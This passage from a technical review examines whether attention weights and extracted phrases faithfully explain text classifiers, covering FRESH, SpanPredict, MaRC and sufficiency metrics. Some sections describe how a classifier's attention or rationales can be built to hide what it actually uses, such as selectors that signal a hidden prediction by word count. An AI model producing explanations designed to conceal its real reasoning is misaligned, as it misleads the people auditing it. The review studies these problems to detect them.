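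| Weights imposed on the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights helped more than those the simple classifier learned, so they were not arbitrary. This is good evidence that trained attention tends to give informative words high weights, but weaker evidence that the LSTM used those words, for the same reason as in Shi and colleagues' naive Bayes test.

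The simple classifier mostly did poorly with the imitating LSTM's weights. On IMDb and SST it did worse than with equal weights, which suggests that the imitator's weights steered it away from useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that ordinary attention has learned something an adversary can't easily replace. Anaemia was an exception, perhaps because the imitator's attention had stayed closer to the original on that dataset.

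But on IMDb the imitator itself classified about as well as the original. With the same setting as in the table, its F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. Its attention was 0.615 away from the original's, out of a possible 0.69. So this was a working classifier, trained as a whole, whose attention was a bad guide to the informative words. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar distance (0.646), so the attention there was harder to change without hurting performance.

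Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that their results partly support Jain and Wallace, but say that the search exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate attention. Both points seem right. In one film review, which called some performances "brilliant and moving", the search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, whereas the imitator still spread it over several. An ordinary developer has no reason to train an imitator. But a developer with something to hide can train a classifier whose attention doesn't reveal a word it uses, so an innocent-looking phrase doesn't prove that a classifier is unbiased.

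### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Jain and Wallace's argument depends on how people interpret a highlighted word. Someone who sees "waste" highlighted will think that the classifier labeled the review negative because of "waste". If the classifier would have produced the same output while attending to "was" instead, the output did not depend on the attention to "waste", and the reader has drawn a false conclusion from the highlight.

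Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention provides an explanation, which need not be the only one ("existence does not entail exclusivity"). A two-class classifier reduces a text to one number, and the 179 positions in an average IMDb review can combine in countless ways to give that number. The classifier still computed one particular set of weights, using a layer trained together with all the others, so showing that different weights would also have worked does not show that these played no part.

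The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, that some readers will be content with one sufficient explanation, and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it is reasonable to demand an exclusive explanation if the aim is to understand how the model as a whole links inputs to outputs. They advise against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction.

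Exclusivity seems too strict as a general rule. In the review with two occurrences of "dreadful", attention on either one is a fair explanation, even though attention on the other would give the same label. Jain and Wallace's example is different because "was" is no evidence of a bad film. Attention on "was" can give the same label only if the hidden state there contains information from the rest of the review. But then the hidden state at "waste" may contain the same information, so the weight there does not show that the word itself mattered. This objection applies even if explanations need not be unique.

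Later research has partly resolved the dispute. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an imitator model produced different attention weights for classification, but not for question answering or inference. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes efficient attention, a modified form of transformer attention that restores a unique link between weights and output. This answers the objection that different weights can produce the same output, but when a hidden state mixes information from several words, a unique weight on it still doesn't identify which word supplied the information.

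*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relies on the argument that attention gives "an" explanation, and supports it by removing the sentences of a legal case that received the most attention and checking whether the predictions change. This argument needs such a check because its conclusion is only that attention could be an explanation.

### When attention follows a word's link to a class

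All these experiments examined finished classifiers. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, asked why training should put attention on informative words in the first place. They mainly analysed a simple two-class model with no mixing, in which each word has a fixed embedding $e$ and two scores:

$$a_e = \frac{e \cdot V}{\lambda}, \qquad s_e = e \cdot W .$$

The attention score $a_e$ goes into the softmax. The polarity score $s_e$ measures how strongly the word pushes the prediction towards the positive or negative class. Training sets the vectors $V$ and $W$, and the developer chooses the scaling factor $\lambda$, often the square root of the embedding's length.

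Sun and Lu worked out how training changes the attention score. Leaving out a term that works in the same direction as the second one here, the change at each step is proportional to

$$\lambda\,(V \cdot W)\,\pi_e + \|V\|^2 \rho_e .$$

Both $\pi_e$ and $\rho_e$ are sums over the word's occurrences in the training texts. $\pi_e$ is positive for words found mostly in positive texts and negative for words found mostly in negative texts. $\rho_e$ compares the word's polarity with that of the whole text. It is positive when the word points to the correct label more strongly than the text does on average, as "excellent" does in positive reviews and "dreadful" does in negative ones. Both sums are close to zero for neutral words.

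If $\lambda\,(V \cdot W)$ is small, the second term dominates and training raises the attention scores of both "excellent" and "dreadful". Attention then tracks a word's link to a class, as people hope. If $\lambda\,(V \cdot W)$ is large, the first term pushes the two scores in opposite directions, and one of the words may end up with less attention than "the".

Experiments supported this. With $\lambda = 10$, words with a strong link to either class generally had higher attention scores than neutral words on SST, IMDb and newsgroup posts. With $\lambda = 100$ on SST, positive words scored below neutral ones. Accuracy barely changed (82.2% and 81.2%), because the attention weights had become nearly equal and the polarity scores largely determined the predictions. A developer who checked only accuracy would not know that the attention scores no longer reflected how strongly words were linked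 to a class.

A high attention weight can also mislead when the attention scores are sound, because the softmax only compares words within a text. Sun and Lu mention the short text "is this progress", where all three words had negative attention scores but "progress" received the largest weight because its score was the least negative. With invented scores of −1.0, −1.2 and −0.2, the weights would be 0.25, 0.20 and 0.55. An extraction rule would return "progress" with over half the attention, though the classifier has learned low scores for all three words. In a model without mixing, a word has the same score in every text, so a program could print the score beside the phrase to warn the reader.

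### Scaling attention by a score for each word

If context in the hidden states is what makes attention unreliable, adding information about the word itself may help. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave every word in the vocabulary a trained score that ignores context, and multiplied it into the weighted average:

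$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i \, s_{x_i} h_i .$$

Here $s_{x_i}$ is the score for word $x_i$. They call the method task-scaling. The simplest version adds up the entries of the word's embedding and multiplies the sum by one trained number for that word. Two more elaborate versions weight the entries separately or pass them through a small convolution, but the simplest did about as well overall.

They tested it on five datasets, with five kinds of encoder (including BERT with an attention layer on top) and two ways of computing attention. They deleted words from the text, unlike Serrano and Smith, who removed only the weights. The figures below are averages for additive attention, the kind in Jain and Wallace's recipe, with the simplest version of task-scaling.

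| Words ranked by | Decision changes after deleting the top word: ordinary / scaled | Share of words deleted before the decision changes: ordinary / scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.4% / 7.3% | 44% / 39% |
| Gradient | 8.2% / 10.2% | 36% / 21% |
| Attention × gradient | 11.7% / 14.0% | 32% / 17% |

When attention was combined with gradients, task-scaling nearly halved the share of words that had to be removed, and it lowered F1 by at most two points. It helped plain attention much less, and made it slightly worse at finding the single most important word. This is probably because the scaled classifier represents a word's importance partly in its attention weight $\alpha_i$ and partly in its score $s_{x_i}$. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes the score, so multiplying the two captures both parts, while a phrase extracted from $\alpha_i$ alone leaves out the score.

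The gains were largest for long texts. In the anaemia notes, which average about 2,200 words, the number of deletions fell from 220 to 44, but those 44 words are scattered across a note and don't form a phrase.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their method beat three attribution methods that do not use attention in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, these compared explanations of scaled classifiers with explanations of unscaled ones, and the other methods usually improved on scaled classifiers too. A decision may also change after fewer deletions because the classifier is more fragile, as in Serrano and Smith's experiments without mixing. Testing each classifier with random deletions as well would help distinguish a better explanation from a more fragile classifier.

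### Adding unreliable weights together

None of the 2019 experiments tested a short run of neighbouring words. Serrano and Smith came closest when they removed whole sentences, but each sentence had its own weight rather than the sum of its words' weights. The experiments therefore don't show what happens to these errors when an extraction rule adds up the weights of neighbouring words.

Whether an extracted phrase still contains the evidence depends on how far the attention has shifted. Serrano and Smith cite research on machine translation in which recurrent networks shifted a word's information to the position next to it. Suppose that such a shift swaps the weights of "convincing" (0.40) and "to" (0.03) in the film review "The plot was not at all convincing to me". A rule that returns the top word now gives "to", which is useless. The cumulative rule adds up the weights of neighbouring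 words, so with a threshold of 0.6 it gives "not at all convincing to", which still contains the evidence.

Suppose instead that "convincing" swaps its weight with the 0.02 on "The", at the other end of the sentence. The cumulative rule then returns "The plot was not", which omits the key word. The cumulative attention is 0.75 in both cases, so the total does not distinguish the sound phrase from the unsound one.

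Phrases can therefore correct the small displacements that a convolution allows, but not the long ones possible with a recurrent network. Adding up the weights of neighbouring words also cannot make attention influence the prediction if it has little effect on it to begin with.

A better remedy is to add up attention times gradient. This score did best in both sets of removal experiments and needs only one extra calculation per text, but it can be negative, which rules out the fast two-pointer search. After choosing a phrase, the programmer can set all of its attention to zero, rescale the rest, and compare the change in the prediction with the change for other runs of the same length.

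### Newer models

Researchers have repeated parts of this work on recent models. In *Reading Why* (November 2026), attention times gradient again did better than attention alone for all three models compared. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives examples from Llama, which are evidence only about plausibility. In them, attention highlighted some of the words that signalled a positive review, but less consistently than a newer method that picked out "engrossing" and "never boring".

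Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested something close to phrase extraction on language models that write answers. They added up the attention on all the tokens of a passage and compared the totals with the effect of deleting the passage. Totals that simply averaged the attention heads were often quite inaccurate. When they instead used deletions to learn how much weight to give each head, the totals predicted the effect of new deletions about as well as methods that need many deletions for every text. Adding up attention over a passage can evidently work if the weights are first calibrated against the model's behaviour.

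Dangal and Shakya (2026) report the most direct recent attempt to alter attention in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation in GPT-2, OPT and two small Llama 3.2 models. That attention rose by 16 to 24% in the models where they report the increase. Performance did not change in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, seemed to get worse in the larger one, and showed no clear overall change in OPT. They conclude that attention describes a model's behavior more than it controls that behavior.

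This test was milder than those of 2019. In one model, the average attention weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, whereas Jain and Wallace moved nearly all the attention in a text. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, but measured many of the effects at distances of 40 to 90 positions. Their models also predicted the next word rather than a label.

Nobody seems to have run the full set of experiments from 2019 (shuffled weights, searches for alternatives, repeated training and imitating classifiers) on text classifiers built from current language models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers have moved on to intervening on whole attention heads, which tests what a head does but not whether a phrase extracted from its weights is the right one. Of the encoders in Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiments,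 BERT was the one whose decisions unscaled attention explained worst, so there is little reason to expect that newer transformers are free of the problem.

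## Classifiers that must decide from the extracted phrase

If the hidden state at "waste" can carry information from the whole review, no rearrangement of the attention weights will show which words the prediction depended on. A more drastic approach is to remove the other words before the prediction, so that a classifier given only "not at all convincing" cannot have used anything else in the review.

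Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola built such a classifier in 2016 by training two networks together, one to pick words and one to label the text from those words. Ordinary gradient training does not work here because each word is either picked or not, so they used reinforcement learning, which gave results that varied a lot from run to run. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided the joint training with FRESH, a method that can use attention weights to pick the words (*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, 2020).

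### How FRESH cuts a text down

FRESH works in four steps:

1. Train a BERT classifier on full texts and their labels.
2. Use it to score every token. In the attention version, the score is the weight from BERT's special classification token in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads and added up over the pieces of each word.
3. Keep $k$ tokens of each text and discard the rest.
4. Train a second BERT classifier on these extracts and the original labels.

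With $a_t$ as the score of token $t$, there are two ways to choose the $k$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{contiguous}} = \{i^*, \dots, i^*+k-1\}, \quad i^* = \arg\max_i \sum_{t=i}^{i+k-1} a_t, \qquad R_{\text{scattered}} = \arg\max_{|R|=k} \sum_{t \in R} a_t .$$

The contiguous rule uses a fixed window. For the film review "The plot was not at all convincing to me" and $k=2$, it returns "all convincing", while the scattered rule returns "not" and "convincing".

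Jain and colleagues set $k$ to the average share of the text that people had marked, rounded to the nearest 10%, or to 20% where nobody had marked anything. They used film-review sentences (SST), news articles on four topics (AG News), abstracts of medical trials, full-length film reviews, and MultiRC, where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes.

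| What the final classifier sees | SST | AG News | Trial abstracts | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Attention, contiguous | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Attention, scattered | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Gradient, contiguous | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Gradient, scattered | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
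| The 2016 design, better of the two types | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Approximate words in an extract | 3 | 6 | 35 | 218 | 59 |

Classifiers do almost as well with a contiguous phrase as with scattered tokens. With attention scores, scattered tokens were clearly better only on AG News, by three points. The other differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. On the trial abstracts, the same method scored anywhere from 0.59 to 0.73 in different runs.

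Attention beat gradients by at least 11 points on SST and lost to them by three or four on MultiRC. Gradients usually did better in the removal experiments, but those tested which weights a finished classifier depended on, whereas FRESH tests which words are useful to a new one. The two sets of results are compatible because attention can point to useful words that the first classifier didn't need.

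The high scores on film reviews are less impressive than they look because the extracted "phrase" is over 200 words long, and the table doesn't compare it with a random passage of the same length. In MultiRC, the final classifier also gets the question and the proposed answer, so it does not decide from the extract alone.

Jain and colleagues also let the length vary, with one budget of words for the whole dataset. They repeatedly extended whichever run of words would gain the most attention from one more word. They describe the results as about the same, but with attention scores the F1 for contiguous extracts fell by 2.6 points on AG News and 2.3 on film reviews. One likely reason is that attention weights sum to 1 in every text, so an extra word tends to add more attention in a short text, and the short texts use up the budget.

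### Whether people can use the extracts

Three crowd workers read each extract from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC passages. They guessed the label and rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to read the extract.

| Extract | Film reviews: correct | Readability | MultiRC: correct | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
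| FRESH, scattered | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
| Random, contiguous | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that people strongly prefer contiguous extracts and that FRESH's extracts are reasonably plausible. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Random contiguous passages were nearly as readable as FRESH's. On MultiRC they were also nearly as useful, and workers were slightly more confident about them (2.85 against 2.78 out of 4).

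The ratings also provide little evidence about attention. The extracts came from the best version of FRESH for each case, and if "best" means the highest F1, three of the four sets used gradient scores instead of attention.

### What the guarantee covers

Jain and colleagues call FRESH "faithful by construction". This is true of the second classifier in a narrow sense, because its only input is the extracted phrase. The guarantee does not cover the first classifier, and they acknowledge that the scores need not be faithful to it. The second classifier doesn't learn to imitate the first either, because it trains on the original labels instead of the first classifier's predictions.

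So a company cannot use FRESH to find out why its existing full-text classifier flagged a comment. It would have to replace the classifier, and the replacement may make many more errors. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, calculate that FRESH makes 90% more errors than a full-text classifier on SST and 50% more on AG News.

The guarantee also leaves open why the first model selected this phrase and not another. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose reviews mentioning Iran are mostly negative in the training data, and the first model selects "disappointed" only when "Iran" has already made it favour a negative label. "Disappointed" then becomes a very reliable sign of a negative review, and the second model predicts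 one. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label, but "Iran" does not appear in the explanation.

Joint training encourages this kind of arrangement because it rewards the selecting network whenever the second network gets the label right. FRESH removes that reward by training the networks separately. But the first network's attention still depends on the whole text, including "Iran", and the second network still learns whatever regularities the extracts contain.

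*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an even simpler trick. An ordinary classifier reads the full review. If it predicts a positive label, the selector passes on the first word, and if it predicts a negative one, the first two words. The second network can then recover the label by counting the words. It is as accurate as the full-text classifier and provably uses only the extract, but the extract doesn't explain the prediction. In a better-disguised version, the selector passes on the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the hidden prediction, and readers would find those words convincing.

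FRESH keeps a fixed share of each text, so the number of words it selects can't reveal the label. To check for other signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict the model's output from the positions of the selected words alone.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Positions chosen by FRESH | Positions chosen by the 2016 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.0% | 52.2% | 59.7% |
| IMDb film reviews | 50.0% | 54.2% | 69.1% |
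| AG News | 25.0% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Trial abstracts | 33.3% | 38.9% | 33.5% |

The positions leak less information about the label in FRESH than in the 2016 design on the first three datasets. The 38.9% on trial abstracts probably isn't a leak, because the most common label makes up 39% of that dataset. Jacovi and Goldberg say that such results don't prove that the second network uses the positions. If it receives the selected words without gaps between them, most of the position information is lost.

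Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable the selection is, using two jointly trained models rather than FRESH. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story", and looked only at cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selected words changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the first, more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give. The second network still saw only the extract, so the guarantee held throughout, but it remained unclear what determined the extract.

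Jacovi and Goldberg recommend reversing the order, so that the classifier predicts a label from the full text before a selector looks for a phrase. The program accepts the phrase only if the classifier gives the same label to the phrase alone. The classifier is also trained on texts with random words hidden, so that short extracts resemble its training data. The selector can't influence the label, so selection doesn't reduce accuracy. But "disappointed" could pass this check even if "Iran" had determined the prediction, because either word might be enough for a negative label. The check shows only that the phrase supports the label, which is less than most readers will assume.

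### A prediction that is a sum of phrases

SpanPredict, a classifier by Subramanian and colleagues, needs only one network to locate phrases and classify the text. It uses attention to find where a phrase starts and ends, so a word in the middle can belong to the phrase even if it receives no attention.

For each phrase, the model has two trained vectors. One gives every token a probability $\tilde p_t$ of being the start, and the other gives it a probability $\tilde q_t$ of being the end. Each is a softmax over simple dot products with the token vectors $e_t$, which is why they call it linear attention. Choosing the likeliest start and end outright would block gradient training, so the model uses running totals:

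$$p_t = \sum_{s \le t} \tilde p_s, \qquad q_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \tilde q_s, \qquad r_t = \frac{p_t\, q_t}{\sum_s p_s\, q_s}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the phrase has started by token $t$, and $q_t$ is the probability that it has not yet ended. Their product is large only between the phrase's start and end. The example below uses invented probabilities.

| | simply | not | very | good | overall |
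|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start here | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| End here | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Already started | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not yet ended | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final weight | 0 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0 |

If the end falls before the start, the product is zero everywhere and the phrase disappears. The model can therefore use fewer phrases than the maximum $J$, which was 3 or 4 for reviews and 7 for medical notes.

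The model then averages the token vectors with these weights, turns each average into a score, and adds the scores:

$$z_j = w \cdot \sum_t r_{j,t}\, e_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_j z_j\Big).$$

Suppose one phrase scores +2.1, another −3.0, and a third is empty. The sum is −0.9, which gives a probability of 0.29 for the positive class. Unlike attention weights, these scores show the direction and size of each contribution, and their sum is exactly the model's output before it is converted to a probability.

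The token vectors come from filters that cover at most five neighbouring words, so little information can enter a phrase from outside. Subramanian and colleagues avoided a recurrent network for this reason. Distant text still has some influence, because a softmax weighs each possible starting point against all the others, so adding a sentence elsewhere can change where a phrase starts.

With only the usual training loss, the phrases came out long and overlapped heavily. The full loss therefore subtracts a bonus, with a small weight, based on the entropy $H$, which is higher the more widely a set of weights is spread:

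$$2\Big[\theta\, H\Big(\tfrac{1}{J}\sum_j r_j\Big) - (1-\theta)\,\tfrac{1}{J}\sum_j H(r_j)\Big].$$

The first term rewards phrases that lie in different places, and the second penalises long ones. For $J$ separate phrases of $L$ evenly weighted words, the bonus is $2[\theta \log J - (1-2\theta)\log L]$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the bonus doesn't depend on $L$, so it discourages overlap but doesn't shorten phrases that are already separate. Lower values of $\theta$ favour short phrases. At $\theta = 0.25$, the model mostly picked out key words.

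Subramanian and colleagues compared SpanPredict with the same network without the phrase mechanism, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. Without the mechanism, the network scored 0.938 on IMDb film reviews and 0.931 on Amazon food reviews. In predicting diagnoses from children's clinical notes, it scored 0.804 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), 0.702 for autism and 0.630 for asthma. SpanPredict's AUC was up to 6% lower, and the drop was generally largest at the settings that gave the shortest phrases. For autism, however, its AUC was at least as high as the other network's at most settings.

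Three native English speakers then rated phrases from the reviews, and three medical residents rated phrases from each set of notes. The model's scores differed significantly between rating levels for the reviews and the ADHD notes, but not for the autism ($p=0.062$) or asthma ($p=0.057$) notes. The agreement on reviews is partly due to how the researchers chose the sample. Before the rating, they removed every phrase whose score pointed away from the true label, so all the positive phrases came from positive reviews and all the negative ones from negative reviews.

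For the medical notes, Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the model may have found risk factors the residents didn't know about. But a model with an AUC of 0.63 may also be relying on accidents of how doctors write notes. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, but the sum of scores does identify which phrases to investigate.

### Choosing the extract separately for each text

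FRESH and SpanPredict both require a new classifier. Someone who wants to explain an existing one still has to choose a scoring method, a length, and contiguous or scattered words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, let a program make these choices for each text. It builds candidate extracts with six scoring methods, including attention and attention times gradient, masks each candidate in turn, and keeps the one whose removal changes the output most:

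$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\ \mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x),\, m(x \setminus R)\big).$$

They rescaled sufficiency so that 0 means the phrase did no better than a blank text and 1 means the model lost no confidence. Suppose the full text gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9, a blank text gives 0.6 and the phrase gives 0.8. The phrase recovers 0.2 of the 0.3 difference between the blank text and the full text, so it scores 0.67. They rescaled comprehensiveness in a similar way, and higher is better for both.

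Each cell gives comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

| Extract | SST | AG News | Trial abstracts | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, best fixed method | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.12 |
| Contiguous, best fixed method | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.17 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.47 / 0.07 |
| Contiguous, method and length chosen per text | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.05 |
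| Method, length and type all chosen per text | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.49 | 0.69 / 0.06 |

Choosing everything separately for each text gave the highest comprehensiveness on all four datasets. Much of this gain follows from the selection method, because the program picks the candidate that changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures almost the same change. Even searching over many random extracts would raise the score somewhat, so a fairer control would be the best of an equal number of random candidates. Sufficiency, which the program did not optimise, mostly fell.

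The results with flexible lengths are more persuasive. The average extract shrank from 20% of the text to about 15% or 16% on three datasets, and from 10% to 7% on the trial abstracts, while comprehensiveness held steady or rose in most comparisons. With attention on SST, however, comprehensiveness fell to about 0.7 times the fixed-length score, which is odd because the search should have been able to choose nearly the same length. Rounding may be the cause, since 20% of an 18-word sentence is only three or four words.

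A short limit can also cut a phrase in half. For "It's just incredibly dull", using attention to select a fixed 20% of the text returned only "incredibly". A search that could select up to 40% and choose any scoring method returned "incredibly dull".

The fixed-method rows show a trade-off that FRESH's results don't show. Removing scattered words usually disrupts a prediction more than removing an unbroken run, but keeping only an unbroken run usually preserves the prediction better. On the trial abstracts, the best unbroken extract had a sufficiency of 0.85, twice that of the best scattered one. This is probably because scattered deletions can remove several repetitions of the same evidence, while a single run gives the classifier something closer to normal text. MultiRC is the exception on both measures.

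Combining methods also helped most when attention was not used alone. On the trial abstracts, dropping attention times gradient from the pool lowered comprehensiveness from 0.84 to 0.70. This is consistent with the removal experiments, where attention times gradient did best.

### What a sufficiency score says about the phrase

No extract in that table scored above 0.12 for sufficiency on MultiRC. Yet FRESH's second classifier, given extracts of the same relative length, reached an F1 of up to 0.67, compared with 0.68 for full texts. Either the extracts held the evidence and the ordinary classifier could not use it in that form, or the question and answer alone were nearly enough to classify the example. A low sufficiency score doesn't distinguish these cases from a bad phrase.

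Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, examined what the sufficiency score measures, using four small transformers, including BERT and the newer ModernBERT, and human rationales from six datasets. They expected a score near zero to identify rationales that help a model learn the task. To test this, they trained models to attend to the marked words, and also to find those words. Neither result was reliably related to the sufficiency score.

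The scores varied with the model as well as the rationale. BERT's confidence tended to fall when it was given only the marked words, while ModernBERT's rose on average. In one film review, a model's confidence in the positive label was higher for "the greatest family-oriented" than for the whole sentence. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how the rest of the text interacts with the phrase, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

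They also found that models were often right about the texts with the highest scores, where the context seemed to matter most. For a BERT classifier trained to attend to the marked words, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the top tenth of texts than on the bottom tenth. Part of this gap arises because the score is the fall in the probability of the correct label. That probability may start at 0.95 for a text the model gets right, but at only 0.2 for one it gets wrong, and then it can't fall by more than 0.2. The highest scores therefore come mostly from texts that the model labels correctly, whatever the quality of the phrase.

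The score is still useful for comparing phrases of the same length from the same text and model, because the starting probability is then the same. A score such as 0.03 is much harder to interpret on its own, because a classifier that labels nearly everything positive would produce it for almost any phrase in a positive review. Chrysostomou and Aletras address this problem with their blank text.

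### Searching for a compact phrase without attention

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, explain an existing classifier without reading its attention. Their method, MaRC, gives every word a mask value $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 and blends the word's embedding with that of the padding token, which BERT learns to ignore during training:

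$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\, b, \qquad \tilde x^{c} = (1-\lambda)\, x + \lambda\, b .$$

The first text keeps the phrase and the second keeps everything else. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to minimise

$$-\log P(c \mid \tilde x) + \log P(c \mid \tilde x^{c}) + \alpha_1 \Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_t \lambda_t\Big)^2 - \alpha_2\, \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_t \log s_t .$$

The first two terms ask for sufficiency and comprehensiveness at once: the phrase should produce class $c$, and the remainder should not. The third keeps the phrase short. The last term favours unbroken phrases by way of the widths $s_t$, which determine how far each word's weight $w_t$ spreads to its neighbours:

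$$\lambda_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-(i-j)^2/s_i}\Big).$$

A word with a weight of 4 and a width of 4 adds 3.1 to the sum for the next word and 1.5 to the sum for the word after that. With a width of 0.5, it adds 0.5 to the first sum and almost nothing to the second. Large widths therefore help include words such as "at all" in "not at all convincing", while small widths still allow a sharp boundary where the classifier's output justifies one.

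Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on a BERT classifier for full-length film reviews. The phrase score uses the same overlap rule as the experiments that trained attention on HateXplain posts. Sufficiency again measures the loss of confidence, so lower is better.

| Method | Phrase F1 | Token F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.163 | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without the width term | 0.091 | 0.447 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
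| Deleting stretches of text in turn | 0.125 | 0.432 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.076 | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley values | 0.079 | 0.428 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, do much better on both measures of faithfulness but much worse at finding the phrases people marked. MaRC's width term, which encourages unbroken phrases, nearly doubled its score for finding those phrases and hardly changed either measure of faithfulness.

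The comparison does not include attention, so it can't show how much better a search is than reading the weights. Even the best phrase score is low. The half-padded embeddings are also unlike anything the classifier saw in training, although Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise during the search to make it less likely to exploit the difference. MaRC takes two to three minutes per text, whereas attention weights are available as soon as the classifier makes its prediction.

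## Phrases whose effect is not the sum of their words

An extraction rule can find the right phrase without showing how its words change each other's meaning. In the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review, "used to be" turns the praise in "my favorite" into a complaint. Suppose a classifier labels the review negative and an attention rule returns all five words. The cumulative attention could be just as high if the classifier had counted the phrase as praise and assigned the negative label because of other words, so the extraction doesn't show that the classifier recognized the complaint, though most readers will assume it did.

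In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) use a phrase whose effect is not the sum of its words to argue for scoring phrases directly. They object that attention weights show neither which class a word supports nor how words interact.

### Direction and interaction

Attention weights are never negative, so adding them up cannot show which class a phrase pushes towards. With a single attention layer, this is easy to fix by adding up attention times gradient instead, because those products can be positive or negative.

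The interaction is harder to recover. Suppose the contributions are −0.1 for "used to be", 0 for "my" and −1.9 for "favorite". The total of −2.0 correctly marks the phrase as negative, but a reader would conclude that the classifier has learned to treat "favorite" as negative. In a recurrent classifier, the more likely explanation is that the hidden state at "favorite" already includes information from "used to be".

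Murdoch and colleagues saw this pattern in four methods that score single words without using attention. All four rated "favorite" as neutral or highly negative in this phrase, although a simple logistic regression gave the word one of its most positive coefficients. Newer models have the same problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive", for which several methods tended to pick out "positive" or a nearby word and miss the phrase.

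### Measuring an interaction by removal

To test whether two parts of a phrase act together, one can remove each part separately and then both. Let $f$ be the classifier's score for the positive class before it becomes a probability. The interaction between parts $A$ and $B$ is

$$I(A,B) = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing).$$

Here are some invented scores for "not good".

| Words present | Score for the positive class |
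|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | −2.0 |
| "good" | +1.5 |
| "not" | −0.3 |
| neither | 0 |

The interaction is −2.0 − 1.5 + 0.3 + 0 = −3.2. If the words acted separately, "good" would add 1.5 and "not" would subtract 0.3, for a total of +1.2. The actual score, −2.0, is 3.2 lower.

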